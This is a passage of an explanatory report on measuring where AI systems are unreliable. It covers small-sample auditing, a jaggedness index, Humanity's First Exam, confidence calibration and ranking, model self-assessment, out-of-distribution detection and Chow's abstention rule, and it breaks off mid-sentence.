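Suppose an auditor has found a group of inputs on which the system may be weak, and the test set contains 50 cases from it. The system gets 5 of them (10%) wrong. Another 50 cases from the same group might easily have produced 2 errors or 9. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate at least 95% of the time. Here it runs from roughly 3% to 22%. A manager who could accept an error rate of 5% but not 15% would learn very little from this test.

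With 500 cases and 50 errors, the interval shrinks to between about 7.5% and 13%. Halving the interval generally takes four times as many cases, which are hard to collect for small groups. If a group makes up 1% of a hospital's patients, a random sample needs about 50,000 patients to include 500 from that group. Buolamwini and Gebru avoided this problem by collecting data from places where underrepresented groups were more common. Their average error rates therefore describe a deliberately balanced set rather than any real population, but an auditor can correct for this by reweighting the groups.

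Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' test set had only 38 subtle hip fractures. The model missed about four of them, so its true miss rate for such fractures could be anywhere from about 3% to 25%. The study had enough cases to show that the model did worse on subtle fractures, but not how much worse.

Combining attributes leaves even fewer examples in each group, because it multiplies the number of groups without adding data. Two sexes, six skin types, five age bands, four hospitals and three makes of scanner give 2 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 720 groups. A test set of 10,000 patients would average 14 per group, and many groups would be empty. The 1,270 people in the parliament photographs include about 271 darker-skinned women, but only one of them is from Finland. Microsoft's program got all of the roughly 27 lighter-skinned women from South Africa right, but its true error rate for such women could still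 be as high as 13%.

Analyzing errors by skin tone and gender separately would have hidden the 20.8% error rate for darker-skinned women. Auditors therefore have to choose between broad groups that may hide a weak area and narrow ones that are too small to measure.

Reporting the worst group can also mislead. Suppose a system errs on exactly 10% of every kind of case, and an auditor tests it on 100 groups of 50 cases each. By chance alone, two or three groups will probably show an error rate of 20% or more, and about as many will show 2% or less, so the system will look very uneven when it isn't. The remedy is to test the worst-looking groups again on new cases, as Johnson and colleagues did for slices. Formal error bounds for each group don't avoid the problem, because they also need enough cases from each group.

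### An index of jaggedness

Auditors can agree on what counts as a case for a chest X-ray program because it does only one job. That is harder for a general-purpose chatbot, which does thousands. Morris and colleagues define jaggedness as a departure from the human pattern of strengths and propose summarising it in a single number.

The jaggedness index starts with the model's score on each task, minus the average human score, divided by the standard deviation of the human scores. This value shows how far the model is above or below the human average, relative to how much people differ. Values are capped at 3 in either direction so that one very large strength does not dominate. The index is the standard deviation of the capped values across all tasks, so a model with the same value on every task scores 0.

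The calculation covered two Google models on two tasks, a mathematics contest and a set of visual puzzles. Humans averaged 6.24 points in mathematics (standard deviation 3.5) and 64.2% on the puzzles (standard deviation 22.8 percentage points).

| Model | Mathematics score | Relative to humans | Visual puzzle score | Relative to humans | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | +1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
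| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | +2.29 | 75% | +0.47 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better at both tasks, and its performance is more even because it improved more on the task where the older model was weak. With only two tasks, the index is half the gap between the two scores.

Morris and colleagues offer these numbers as an illustration. They are not evidence that Google's models are becoming more even, because adding a third task could reverse the result. If Gemini 3 Pro scored two standard deviations below people on that task, its index would rise from 0.91 to 1.76. If it scored 1.38 standard deviations above people, which is its average on the first two tasks, its index would fall to 0.74.

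The indices also depend on which people set the baseline. In mathematics, the baseline comes from human experts. Most ordinary adults would score close to zero in that contest, so against them both models would probably reach the cap of 3. Their indices would then be 2.01 and 1.27.

Nobody has a neutral list of tasks for measuring how uneven current AI systems are. Morris and colleagues consider basing one on cognitive abilities (psychologists distinguish about ten to twenty), practical skills (one European catalogue lists about 14,000), or the tasks people bring to AI systems, which change over time.

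Even a perfect index would be of limited use for handling weak areas, because a user can't tell from a score of 0.91 which tasks to keep away from the model. The scores for individual tasks, which Morris and colleagues call a jaggedness profile, are more useful for that.

### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, released in November 2026, measures unevenness between questions that are almost the same. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 easy questions in 136 families, each with an original question, called the seed, and three variations. One seed shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

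Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, and the best five got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single attempt. They also used a stricter score, which requires a model to get all four questions in a family right on repeated attempts. The top five averaged 85.8% on this score, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, names OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the top model.

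The models could usually do the tasks, but not every time. When one success in four attempts was enough, the top five models solved every family. The least reliable of 12 representative models solved at least 98.5% of the families under this rule, but only 18.6% under the strict one. Someone who tries such a model once on a task and sees it succeed could easily conclude that it can be trusted to do the task unsupervised.

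Visual mistakes account for 73% of the remaining errors. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, breaks this down further, with 31% for misjudging a position, direction or path and 23% for miscounting objects. The exam has more questions with pictures (316) than without (228), but even allowing for that, a question with a picture produced about twice as many errors as one without. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

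These scores make models look worse than they would on a random sample of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed only if at least one of five models, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, had got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also wanted failures that an ordinary person would find absurd. This is a good way to collect weak areas, but the scores don't estimate how often models fail at easy questions in everyday use.

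The exam also has the sample-size problem, with 12 questions in three families on basic arithmetic and only eight in two families on cause and effect. Its results are much more reliable for pictures as a whole than for any one of its 20 categories.

### Predicting failures from what a task demands

All the methods so far measure errors on already tested tasks, but a buyer often wants to know how a system will do on an untested one. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, compare this problem to predicting a high jump. Knowing that an athlete has cleared 85% of her jumps doesn't help much if nobody recorded the heights. If she reliably clears two metres and fails above that, we can predict that she will fail at three.

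A capability profile attempts to do the same for AI. Prunty and colleagues list 18 capabilities, including several kinds of memory and the ability to understand objects, space and other people. For each one, experts write a rubric that describes six levels of demand, from 0, where a question doesn't need the capability at all, to 5, which only a small minority of people could manage. A language model then uses the rubrics to rate the level of each capability that thousands of existing test questions demand. The researchers run an AI system on these questions and estimate the level at which it starts to fail on each capability.

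In principle, this makes failures on new tasks predictable. A system that handles memory demands up to level 3 should do poorly on a task that requires level 4, even if nobody has tested it on that task. Prunty and colleagues argue that a weaker system with predictable failures is easier to deploy than a stronger one that fails unpredictably, much as system B did better than system A once someone could flag system B's weak cases.

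The method builds on ADeLe, a framework Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2025. They reported that the demand levels predicted success on individual questions from new tasks better than the statistical predictors they used for comparison. This is direct evidence for the idea, though test questions are more clearly defined than most jobs.

There is less evidence from workplaces. Prunty and colleagues tested their own version on simulated test-takers whose abilities they had set, and it recovered those abilities. This shows that the calculations work, but not that a real system's profile predicts its performance in an office. They also profiled six real AI systems and asked 410 employees in six fields to rate how important each capability was to their work, but not what level of it the work required. The resulting scores can therefore rank tasks by how promising they look for AI, but they can't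 predict whether a system will perform well enough on any one of them. Prunty and colleagues recommend using the scores to choose what to try, then running a pilot.

In their results, the six systems' performance varied more between capabilities than between model families. If this holds more widely, a buyer unhappy with one system's weak areas may find similar ones in a competitor's product.

### Groups that nobody defined or sampled

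Every method in this section works only if someone has collected the right cases. An auditor who splits a test set by recorded attributes will miss a weakness that depends on something nobody wrote down. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), a paper on medical imaging, notes that clinically important failures don't always match the information developers have about patients. For instance, a model may fail on scans from one machine with unusual settings, while the records list only the patients' age and sex.

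Slice discovery is supposed to fill this gap, but it can miss failures because many tools cluster cases by the internal state of the model under test. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that developers train networks to ignore irrelevant differences, such as small variations in how a scanner forms an image. If one of these differences does cause errors, the model's internal state may contain little trace of it, and the affected cases won't form a cluster.

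No method of sorting test cases can reveal failures on cases missing from the test set. If a carmaker has no photographs of stop signs in snow, its software can't group them, and an auditor won't see errors on them. Bhatia's puzzle program had this problem, since no way of splitting its random test boards would have produced a group of nearly solved ones. A capability profile might have done no better, because it predicts failures where a task's demands are high, and the demands of a board one move from solved are very low.

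## Can a system tell when it is likely to be wrong?

An audit misses any weak area for which nobody collected test cases. A confidence score could help catch mistakes in those areas, because the system produces one for every case it handles, including kinds no auditor thought of. If the score reliably drops when the system is about to make a mistake, nobody needs a list of weak areas. The post office's machine would then set aside any envelope it was likely to misread, whether because of a smudge, a foreign address or glitter pen.

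### Calibration and ranking

Calibration means that confidence scores match how often the answers are right, so that 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. Ranking means that right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. Scores can have either property without the other.

Good calibration on average can hide a weak area, just as good average accuracy can. System B from earlier errs on half of 200 cases and on none of the other 800, so it is right 90% of the time. If it reports 90% confidence in every answer, it is perfectly calibrated overall. But a score that never changes can't show which answers are more likely to be wrong, and 90% is far too high for the 200 cases where the system is right only half the time.

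*The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes the reverse case. A model is right half the time, and it scores every right answer at 75% and every wrong answer at 25%. The scores are poorly calibrated, since answers scored at 75% are always right and those scored at 25% never are. But rejecting answers scored below 50% would catch every error.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers. They then average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

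ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right in bin − average confidence in bin|

They measure ranking with the AUROC, which is calculated the same way as the AUC in the chest X-ray study. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

Suppose the address machine reads ten envelopes with these results:

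| Confidence | Envelopes | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The machine is right on 80% of the first row and 40% of the second, so the gaps are 10 and 20 percentage points and the ECE is 0.15. Pairing each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 12 of them, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has the higher score in 2. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) ÷ 24, or 0.71. System B's constant 90% has an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. The score that Subramani and colleagues describe has an ECE of 0.25 and an AUROC of 1.

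A third measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the system's confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It depends on both properties, and a lower score is better.

Calibration is easier to repair than ranking, but ranking matters more for finding weak areas. If answers given with 90% confidence have been right 70% of the time, a developer can relabel 90% as 70%. This works only if future cases resemble past ones, and it can't improve the ranking because the answers stay in the same order of confidence.

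### Missing knowledge and unclear cases

A system that reads postcodes may misread a clearly written one in an unusual hand because its training data contained nothing like it. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. More training, or a clerk who has seen such handwriting before, can supply that knowledge. Neither will help with a smudge that could be a 1 or a 7, which nobody can read reliably. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which lies in the case itself, and the post office has to look for other information, such as the street name.

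Requests to language models can be unclear in the same way. *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) uses the term "ambiguity collapse" for a model giving a single confident answer to an input with several valid readings. If a customer asks for a flight to San José, a good travel agent checks whether they mean California or Costa Rica.

A single score doesn't distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty, but comparing the scores of several networks sometimes does. If two networks classify the same handwritten digit and both give 50% to a 1 and 50% to a 7, the digit is probably unclear. If one gives 99% to a 1 and the other gives 99% to a 7, the average is again 50%, but the networks disagree, which suggests that they were trained on too few examples of that handwriting.

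### Where confidence scores come from

The easiest scores to compute are the system's own output probabilities. A classifier computes a probability for each label, and a language model computes one for each token, a word or piece of a word. Multiplying the token probabilities gives a probability for the whole answer with almost no extra computation. But if a model could phrase a correct answer in ten ways, each phrasing may have a low probability because the total is split among them. Sellers of commercial models also often hide these probabilities, and ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) cite evidence in *ConfidenceBench* that training on human feedback distorts them.

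An ensemble is a set of networks that developers train separately on the same task, usually from different random starting points. The ensemble's confidence is lower when its networks disagree. Five networks take about five times as much computation to train and run as one, which makes ensembles impractical for the largest models.

A related method that takes less computation is to ask one language model the same question several times, with some randomness in its output, and count how often the answers match. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, refines this by grouping answers that mean the same thing. If the share of answers in group i is p_i, the entropy is −Σ p_i ln p_i. Suppose four of five answers are different ways of naming Paris and the fifth is Lyon. The entropy is 0.50, compared with 0 if all five mean Paris. Without the grouping, five differently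 worded answers would score 1.61, the maximum, even if they all meant Paris. The method needs no extra training, but each question requires generating five answers and comparing their meanings.

Users can also ask for a confidence figure along with the answer. This stated confidence adds a few tokens and works with any chatbot. In self-verification, the model is asked in a second, short pass whether its answer is correct, and the score is the probability it assigns to "True".

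A developer can also get a confidence score by training probes, like the ones Tsiokos used, to predict which answers are right. The probes take very little compute to run, but the developer needs access to the model's internals and answers already marked right or wrong.

### Testing the scores on small models

In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) tested self-verification on five small open models. One of them, Alibaba's Qwen-7B, got 39.8% of the questions wrong on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Phalod then measured its error rate at 80% coverage, meaning that the model answered only the 80% of questions with the highest confidence scores. The error rate fell only to 36.9% when the score was the average log-probability per token, but to 27.1% when the score came from self-verification.

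The average that self-verification beat was a weak baseline, with an AUROC of only 0.56. Adding up the log-probabilities instead of averaging them reduced the error to 23.5%, with no second pass. The sum also changes which option the model picks, so part of this gain comes from better answers. When the model skipped half the questions, the error was 12.1% with self-verification and 14.8% with the sum.

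The gains were much smaller on TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit popular misconceptions. At 80% coverage, self-verification cut Qwen-7B's errors from 44.4% to 39.5%, and the sum cut them to 37.5%. For TinyLlama, the smallest model, self-verification had an AUROC of 0.36, so wrong answers usually got higher scores than right ones. Phalod suggests that a model may be able to detect shaky reasoning but not a fluent falsehood, though the two tests differ in too many ways to establish this.

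A model can also learn to predict whether it will succeed before it answers. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) had six small open models attempt each training problem five times. They labelled a mathematics problem solvable if at least one attempt succeeded, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three did. They then trained each model with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of +1 when its prediction matched the label and −1 otherwise.

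They scored the predictions by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to the solvable and the unsolvable problems. Before training, the models scored 0.49 to 0.74 in mathematics and 0.42 to 0.55 in science. Afterwards they scored 0.75 to 0.89 and 0.57 to 0.69. For one model, Qwen3-4B, Yang and colleagues compared several methods on mathematics:

| Method | What it requires for each problem | Macro F1 |
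|---|---|---|
| Best untrained score from the question alone | No answer | 0.57 |
| Lowest token probability in the answer | One answer | 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy | Five answers | 0.75 |
| Agreement among answers | Five answers | 0.78 |
| Trained self-assessment | About 151 tokens, before answering | 0.80 |

The trained model is only slightly better than agreement among five answers, so its main advantage is that it saves computation by handing a problem over without first trying to solve it.

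When Yang and colleagues trained the models to imitate the correct labels directly, the models kept on average only 34% of their ability to solve the mathematics problems and 20% of their ability in science. With reinforcement learning, they kept all of it. Training a model to predict its failures can therefore make it fail more often, and those extra failures can account for part of its improvement at predicting them.

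The trained predictions were also partly specific to each model, rather than reflecting only which problems are hard in general. When Yang and colleagues controlled for an unrelated model's success on the same coding problems, the predictions still had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.32 with the model's own success. When they instead controlled for the model's own success, the predictions' correlation with the unrelated model's success was below 0.1.

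Probes, which read a model's internal state, outperformed simple relabelling of the output probabilities on one task but barely did so on another. Subramani and colleagues compared the two methods across six models, using a 0-to-1 measure of how well each score supports decisions to trust or reject an answer. On a task in which models call software tools, relabelling scored 0.78 and the best probe 0.88. On summaries of scientific papers, relabelling scored 0.77 and the best probe 0.78.

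Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave small models multi-step arithmetic problems and, in some of them, replaced an earlier result with a wrong one. A probe of the models' internal activations could tell altered problems from clean ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.98. But it was close to chance at predicting whether a model would recover from the alteration or give a wrong final answer.

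### Frontier models and agents

Larger models are generally better at stating their confidence, but the improvement is uneven. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 commercial models 200 multiple-choice questions and compared their Brier scores, where lower is better. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and reported 25% confidence each time would score 0.19. The best two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.10, about the same as the one person who took the test. Five models did worse than the random guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.37.

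Some newer models are well calibrated on average. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that most models from June 2026 were overconfident on this task, by up to 29 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the leading models in July, was off by only 0.1 points. But calibration had improved more than the ability to flag individual mistakes. Even in the best case, the July models' confidence was only about 12 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

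In mathematics, by contrast, a model overestimated what it could solve. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of resolving, and estimate its chance for each. Its estimates for the 87 suitable conjectures averaged 61.7%, but it resolved only nine (10.3%). An estimate of 50% for every conjecture would have earned a better Brier score.

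The ranking was still useful, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model resolved four (24%) of the 17 conjectures with estimates of 75% or more, and five (7%) of the other 70. A mathematician with limited time should start at the top of the list but not trust the estimates themselves. The ranking result is uncertain because there were only nine successes, some of which used related arguments. The model had also picked the problems itself, which favours ones it was too optimistic about.

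AI agents are generally poor at predicting their own success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 100 software repairs. After each repair, a second copy of the same model inspected the result and estimated the chance that the repair worked.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
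| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

Estimates made before the work began ranked the tasks slightly better for all three models, though the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair distracts the reviewer from how hard the task was. When they told the reviewer to look for bugs, its estimates became less inflated, but each review cost $0.52 instead of $0.23. The GPT model, however, lowered its estimates for good and bad repairs alike. Relabelling the original estimates improved calibration more and required no second review.

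*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) offered models coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The models chose sensibly given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted too many contracts. Some models became more selective after a few failures, while others hardly changed. Newer and larger models were not generally better at ranking tasks by their chances of success, although the Claude models improved over time.

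Asking an agent to report its uncertainty in more detail can also make it slightly worse at its task. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), average success across five models and five benchmarks fell from 28.6% to 27.0% as the requested uncertainty reports became more elaborate.

### Mistakes that don't lower the score

Most of these scores measure some form of uncertainty, so they can miss errors that a system makes with high confidence. One cause of such errors is a misleading correlation in the training data. For example, the X-ray model that had partly learned to recognise chest drains may give an untreated collapsed lung low odds of disease, which would look like a confident all-clear. An ensemble may not help, because all its networks would train on the same X-rays and could learn the same shortcut.

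Repeated sampling tends to miss errors that a model makes consistently. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question on 95% of its attempts, five samples will all match that answer about 77% of the time (0.95⁵), in which case the semantic entropy will be zero. Occasional errors are easier to catch, because a model that gives a particular wrong answer on 20% of its attempts will give it five times in a row only 0.03% of the time.

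Many failures on Humanity's First Exam were occasional slips, which repeated sampling should expose. But most of the models failed the same spatial question, so asking a second model wouldn't have helped much. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, the three models predicted whether they would pass or fail each repair before starting it. They made the same prediction for 87% of the repairs, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

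### Unfamiliar inputs

Distribution shift can also make a confidence score that worked in testing stop working in use. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues showed this in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) by testing image classifiers, among other models, on pictures increasingly distorted by noise, blur and similar effects. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion increased. Adjusting the scores using undistorted pictures worked well for those pictures but much less well for distorted ones. Ensembles performed best under distortion, and five networks were enough for most of the benefit.

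Newer results are mixed. The models that Yang and colleagues trained only on mathematics or science could also predict, to some extent, which programming problems they would solve. The smallest model scored 0.64 on programming after training on mathematics, compared with 0.36 without training. After the same training, it scored 0.80 on mathematics.

A model's stated confidence can be a poor guide to its accuracy even on fairly ordinary tasks. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave several leading models a short quiz on reading charts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reported an average confidence of about 98%, but GPT-5.6 Sol got 97% of the answers right and Gemini got 84%. Sánchez also had models answer financial questions from a folder of documents. Gemini's accuracy fell from 85% to 68% when the folder also held irrelevant files. Sánchez concludes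 that the models' stated confidence was much the same whether they were right or wrong.

A separate detector could perhaps flag unfamiliar inputs before the system tries to answer them. Developers often build one by measuring how far the network's internal representation of a new input lies from those of the training data. Such a detector might have caught the nearly solved boards that Bhatia's puzzle program failed on. Detectors like this are hard to build, though, because developers have plenty of familiar examples but, by definition, few or no unfamiliar ones.

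Fang, Li and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that the problem of detecting unfamiliar inputs has no general solution. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap, no learning method can come close to the best possible rule for every kind of unfamiliar input, however many familiar examples it is given.

Suppose, for example, that some ordinary envelopes carry a short handwritten code. If next year's unfamiliar mail contains no such codes, the machine should go on reading envelopes that carry them. But if a new courier sends many envelopes whose labels look like these codes but mean something else, the machine should set most envelopes with such marks aside. The training envelopes are the same in both cases, so collecting more of them won't show which rule is right.

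Fang and colleagues also proved that detection can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, if there are infinitely many possible inputs and the detector can draw only a limited range of boundaries. Detection is learnable if, for example, the two kinds of input never overlap, the number of possible inputs is finite, and the detector can draw any boundary between them. In general, detection is learnable only if a single rule can work nearly as well as possible against every kind of unfamiliar input at once.

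Detectors can still be useful despite the theorem. A hospital can test its detector on scans from three other makes of scanner, and may well find that it flags them. But the hospital can't infer from this that the detector will flag a fourth make. A detector may also flag unfamiliar scans that the system would have read correctly, and it will miss errors on familiar ones.

### Which weak areas need an outside check

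All these tests score individual answers or tasks. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (Kim and Moon, 2026) asked directly about weak areas. It tested 33 models that handle pictures and text, using tasks such as counting objects, reading text and judging distances. Before answering any test questions, each model received two examples of one kind of task and estimated how many of 100 such questions it would get right.

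Of 26 open models, 23 overestimated their accuracy, and the average estimate was 84% against an actual 72%. When two tasks were compared, these models' estimates identified the harder one only 52% of the time, which is close to chance. Even a model with an accurate average estimate could misjudge where it was weak. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted 86% and achieved 87%, but it expected to do worst at finding small details in large pictures, which was one of its best tasks, at 94%. Most open models also predicted nearly the same accuracy for counting 21 to 50 objects as for counting one to three.

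Kim and Moon trained models to predict their own accuracy. The models learned their overall accuracy, but when given two new kinds of task, they identified the harder one only 48% to 68% of the time. Yang and colleagues' results were more encouraging, though their models judged one problem at a time, in text.

The models' answer probabilities were more informative than their predictions. Kim and Moon had each model answer five questions of each kind and averaged the probabilities it gave to its own answers. In 23 of the 26 open models, this average correlated to some degree with the model's particular strengths and weaknesses. A developer can compute the average without marked answers, and could use it to decide which kinds of task to audit first. But the correlation averaged only 0.26, which is too weak to replace the audit.

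A system can flag some of its own weak areas, mainly those where its answers vary between attempts or where it gives several options similar probabilities. Training can extend this ability to problems much like the ones it practised on. The system is poor at detecting errors it makes consistently, errors in long tasks whose results look plausible, and errors on inputs unlike anything its developers tested. These cases need an outside check, such as a test that runs the repaired software, a second scan, or a person with different information.

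In some fields, human judgment helps identify where a model is likely to be wrong. In *SciPredict* (2026), a test of forecasting the results of scientific experiments, the models' confidence did not separate their right forecasts from their wrong ones. Human experts' ratings were a better guide, as the models were more accurate on experiments that the experts considered easier to predict.

Other AI models can help too, depending on whether one uses their accuracy or their opinions. In Kim and Moon's study, the other models' average accuracy, measured by marking their answers, identified the harder of two tasks 94% of the time. When Kaddour and colleagues collected three models' opinions about whether a repair would succeed, the models mostly agreed with one another but were usually wrong.

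## When should a system decline to answer?

A confidence score prevents errors only if someone sets a threshold below which the system declines to answer. The best threshold depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

### Chow's rule

In 1957, C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked out the best threshold for machines that read cheques and other business documents. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an error, c for abstaining and zero for a right answer. If an answer has a chance p of being right, its average penalty is 1 − p, while the penalty for abstaining is always c. The system should therefore answer only when 1 − p ≤ c, or equivalently p ≥ 1 − c.

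If c is 0.1, the system should answer only when it has at least a 90% chance of being right. If c is 0.4, a 60% chance is enough. If the post office's machine has a 70% chance of reading an envelope correctly, the expected loss from letting it do so is 0.3, so the envelope should go to the clerk when c is 0.1 but to the machine when c is 0.4.

The cost of abstaining, c, includes the cost of any mistakes made afterwards. If the clerk misreads 5% of the declined envelopes, and the clerk's time on each one costs a twentieth as much as an error, then c is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1 times the cost of an error.

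Even when applied perfectly, this rule minimizes the total cost but doesn't eliminate harm. With c at 0.1, the machine still reads envelopes that have a 10% chance of going astray, because giving them to the clerk would cost at least as much.

The rule also assumes that p is the true probability. In the earlier calibration example, the machine scored five envelopes at 90% and five at 60%, but it read only 80% and 40% of them correctly. Suppose those lower figures are the true chances. If c is 0.1 and the machine applies the rule to its scores, it reads the first five and declines the rest, for a total penalty of one error plus 5 × 0.1, or 1.5. Declining all ten would have reduced the penalty to 1. If c is 0.4, it reads all ten and makes four errors, for a penalty of 4. Declining the second five would have reduced that to 3.

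The other assumption is that the losses from errors and from declining are known and constant. In practice, declining an envelope causes more trouble in December, when the clerk is already behind. Chow also pointed out that misreading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than misreading it as a nine, and gave a more general rule with a separate loss for each kind of mistake.

Often nobody can say how much worse an error is than an abstention. A manager can instead set a maximum error rate and have the system answer as many cases as possible, or set the share of cases to answer and minimise the errors. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that both approaches lead to the same strategy as Chow's. The system answers cases whose chance of error is below a cutoff and, if necessary, chooses at random which cases at the cutoff to answer.

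If a system declines a fixed share of cases, overconfident scores do no harm as long as they rank the cases correctly. Chow's rule, which uses a known penalty for declining, also needs the scores to be well calibrated.

Kanal's 1974 survey, *Patterns in Pattern Recognition*, describes another result of Chow's that helps when the cost is unknown. If a system declines every case with more than a 10% chance of error, then declining another 100 borderline cases prevents about ten errors. A manager who can't put a number on c may still be able to judge whether that is worthwhile.

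### Coverage and selective risk

Let g(x) be 1 if the system answers case x and 0 if it declines. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define the two basic measures as follows, where E means the average over all cases and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one:

coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[loss × g(x)] ÷ E[g(x)]

On a test set, coverage is the share of cases that the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.

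Suppose the machine reads ten new envelopes, and staff rank its answers from most to least confident. The sixth, ninth and tenth are wrong. Raising the threshold removes answers from the bottom of the list. The last two columns give the total cost under Chow's scheme.

| Answers given | Coverage | Wrong | Selective risk | Cost if c = 0.1 | Cost if c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
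| 9 | 90% | 2 | 22.2% | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 80% | 1 | 12.5% | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 70% | 1 | 14.3% | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 60% | 1 | 16.7% | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 50% | 0 | 0% | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. Selective risk doesn't always fall as the system answers less. When coverage drops from 80% to 60%, the machine loses two right answers and keeps its one wrong answer, so the risk rises. The best point on the curve depends on c. Answering five envelopes is best if c is 0.1, and answering eight is best if c is 0.4.

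### The area under the curve

Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, and a smaller area is better. For a test set, this area is the average of the selective risks after one answer, two answers and so on up to all of them. Here it is (0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0.167 + 0.143 + 0.125 + 0.222 + 0.300) ÷ 10, or 0.096.

Franc and colleagues show that the area under the risk-coverage curve is the selective risk to expect if someone picks the coverage at random, with every level equally likely. A post office manager who needs a machine to read at least 80% of the mail has no use for its error rate at 20% coverage, but the area gives that error rate the same weight as the one at 80%.

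The area also depends heavily on the most confident answers. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, write the area as a weighted sum of errors. With ten answers, an error on the most confident one adds 0.29 to the area and an error on the least confident adds 0.01. This weighting makes sense because a very confident error gets past almost any threshold, but it also means that one unlucky case can change the result of a small test.

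Another objection is that the area mixes accuracy with ranking. A machine that misreads one envelope in ten but assigns random scores has an average area of 0.10, almost the same as the machine above, which makes three times as many errors but ranks most of them near the bottom. One remedy is to subtract the smallest area possible with the same number of errors. For the machine above, with three errors in ten, that minimum is 0.065, which leaves an excess of 0.031.

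*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) reviews several alternative summary measures and the objections to them. The AUROC, for instance, measures only ranking, so a system with a better AUROC can have a worse risk-coverage curve. Someone choosing a system learns more from the selective risk at the coverage they plan to use than from any of these summaries.

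### When zero error is possible

Chow's 1957 paper also described an error-free reader, which accepts a printed mark only if exactly one character could have produced it. El-Yaniv and Wiener extended this idea to systems that learn from examples.

Suppose a depot sends parcels above a certain weight by truck and the rest by van. The limit is a whole number of kilograms, and a machine has to learn it from past parcels. Among those parcels, the heaviest sent by van weighed 18 kg and the lightest sent by truck weighed 23 kg, so the limit could be anything from 18 to 22 kg. All five possible limits put a 10 kg parcel in the van and a 40 kg parcel on the truck, so the machine can sort those. But a 20 kg parcel would go by truck if the limit were 18 or 19 kg and by van otherwise, so the machine declines to answer.

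This machine never makes a mistake, because the true limit is always among those that fit. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that no method that guarantees zero errors can answer more cases. Any answer for the 20 kg parcel, for example, would be wrong under at least one of the limits that still fit.

They also worked out how much coverage this takes away. If there are K possible rules and m training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

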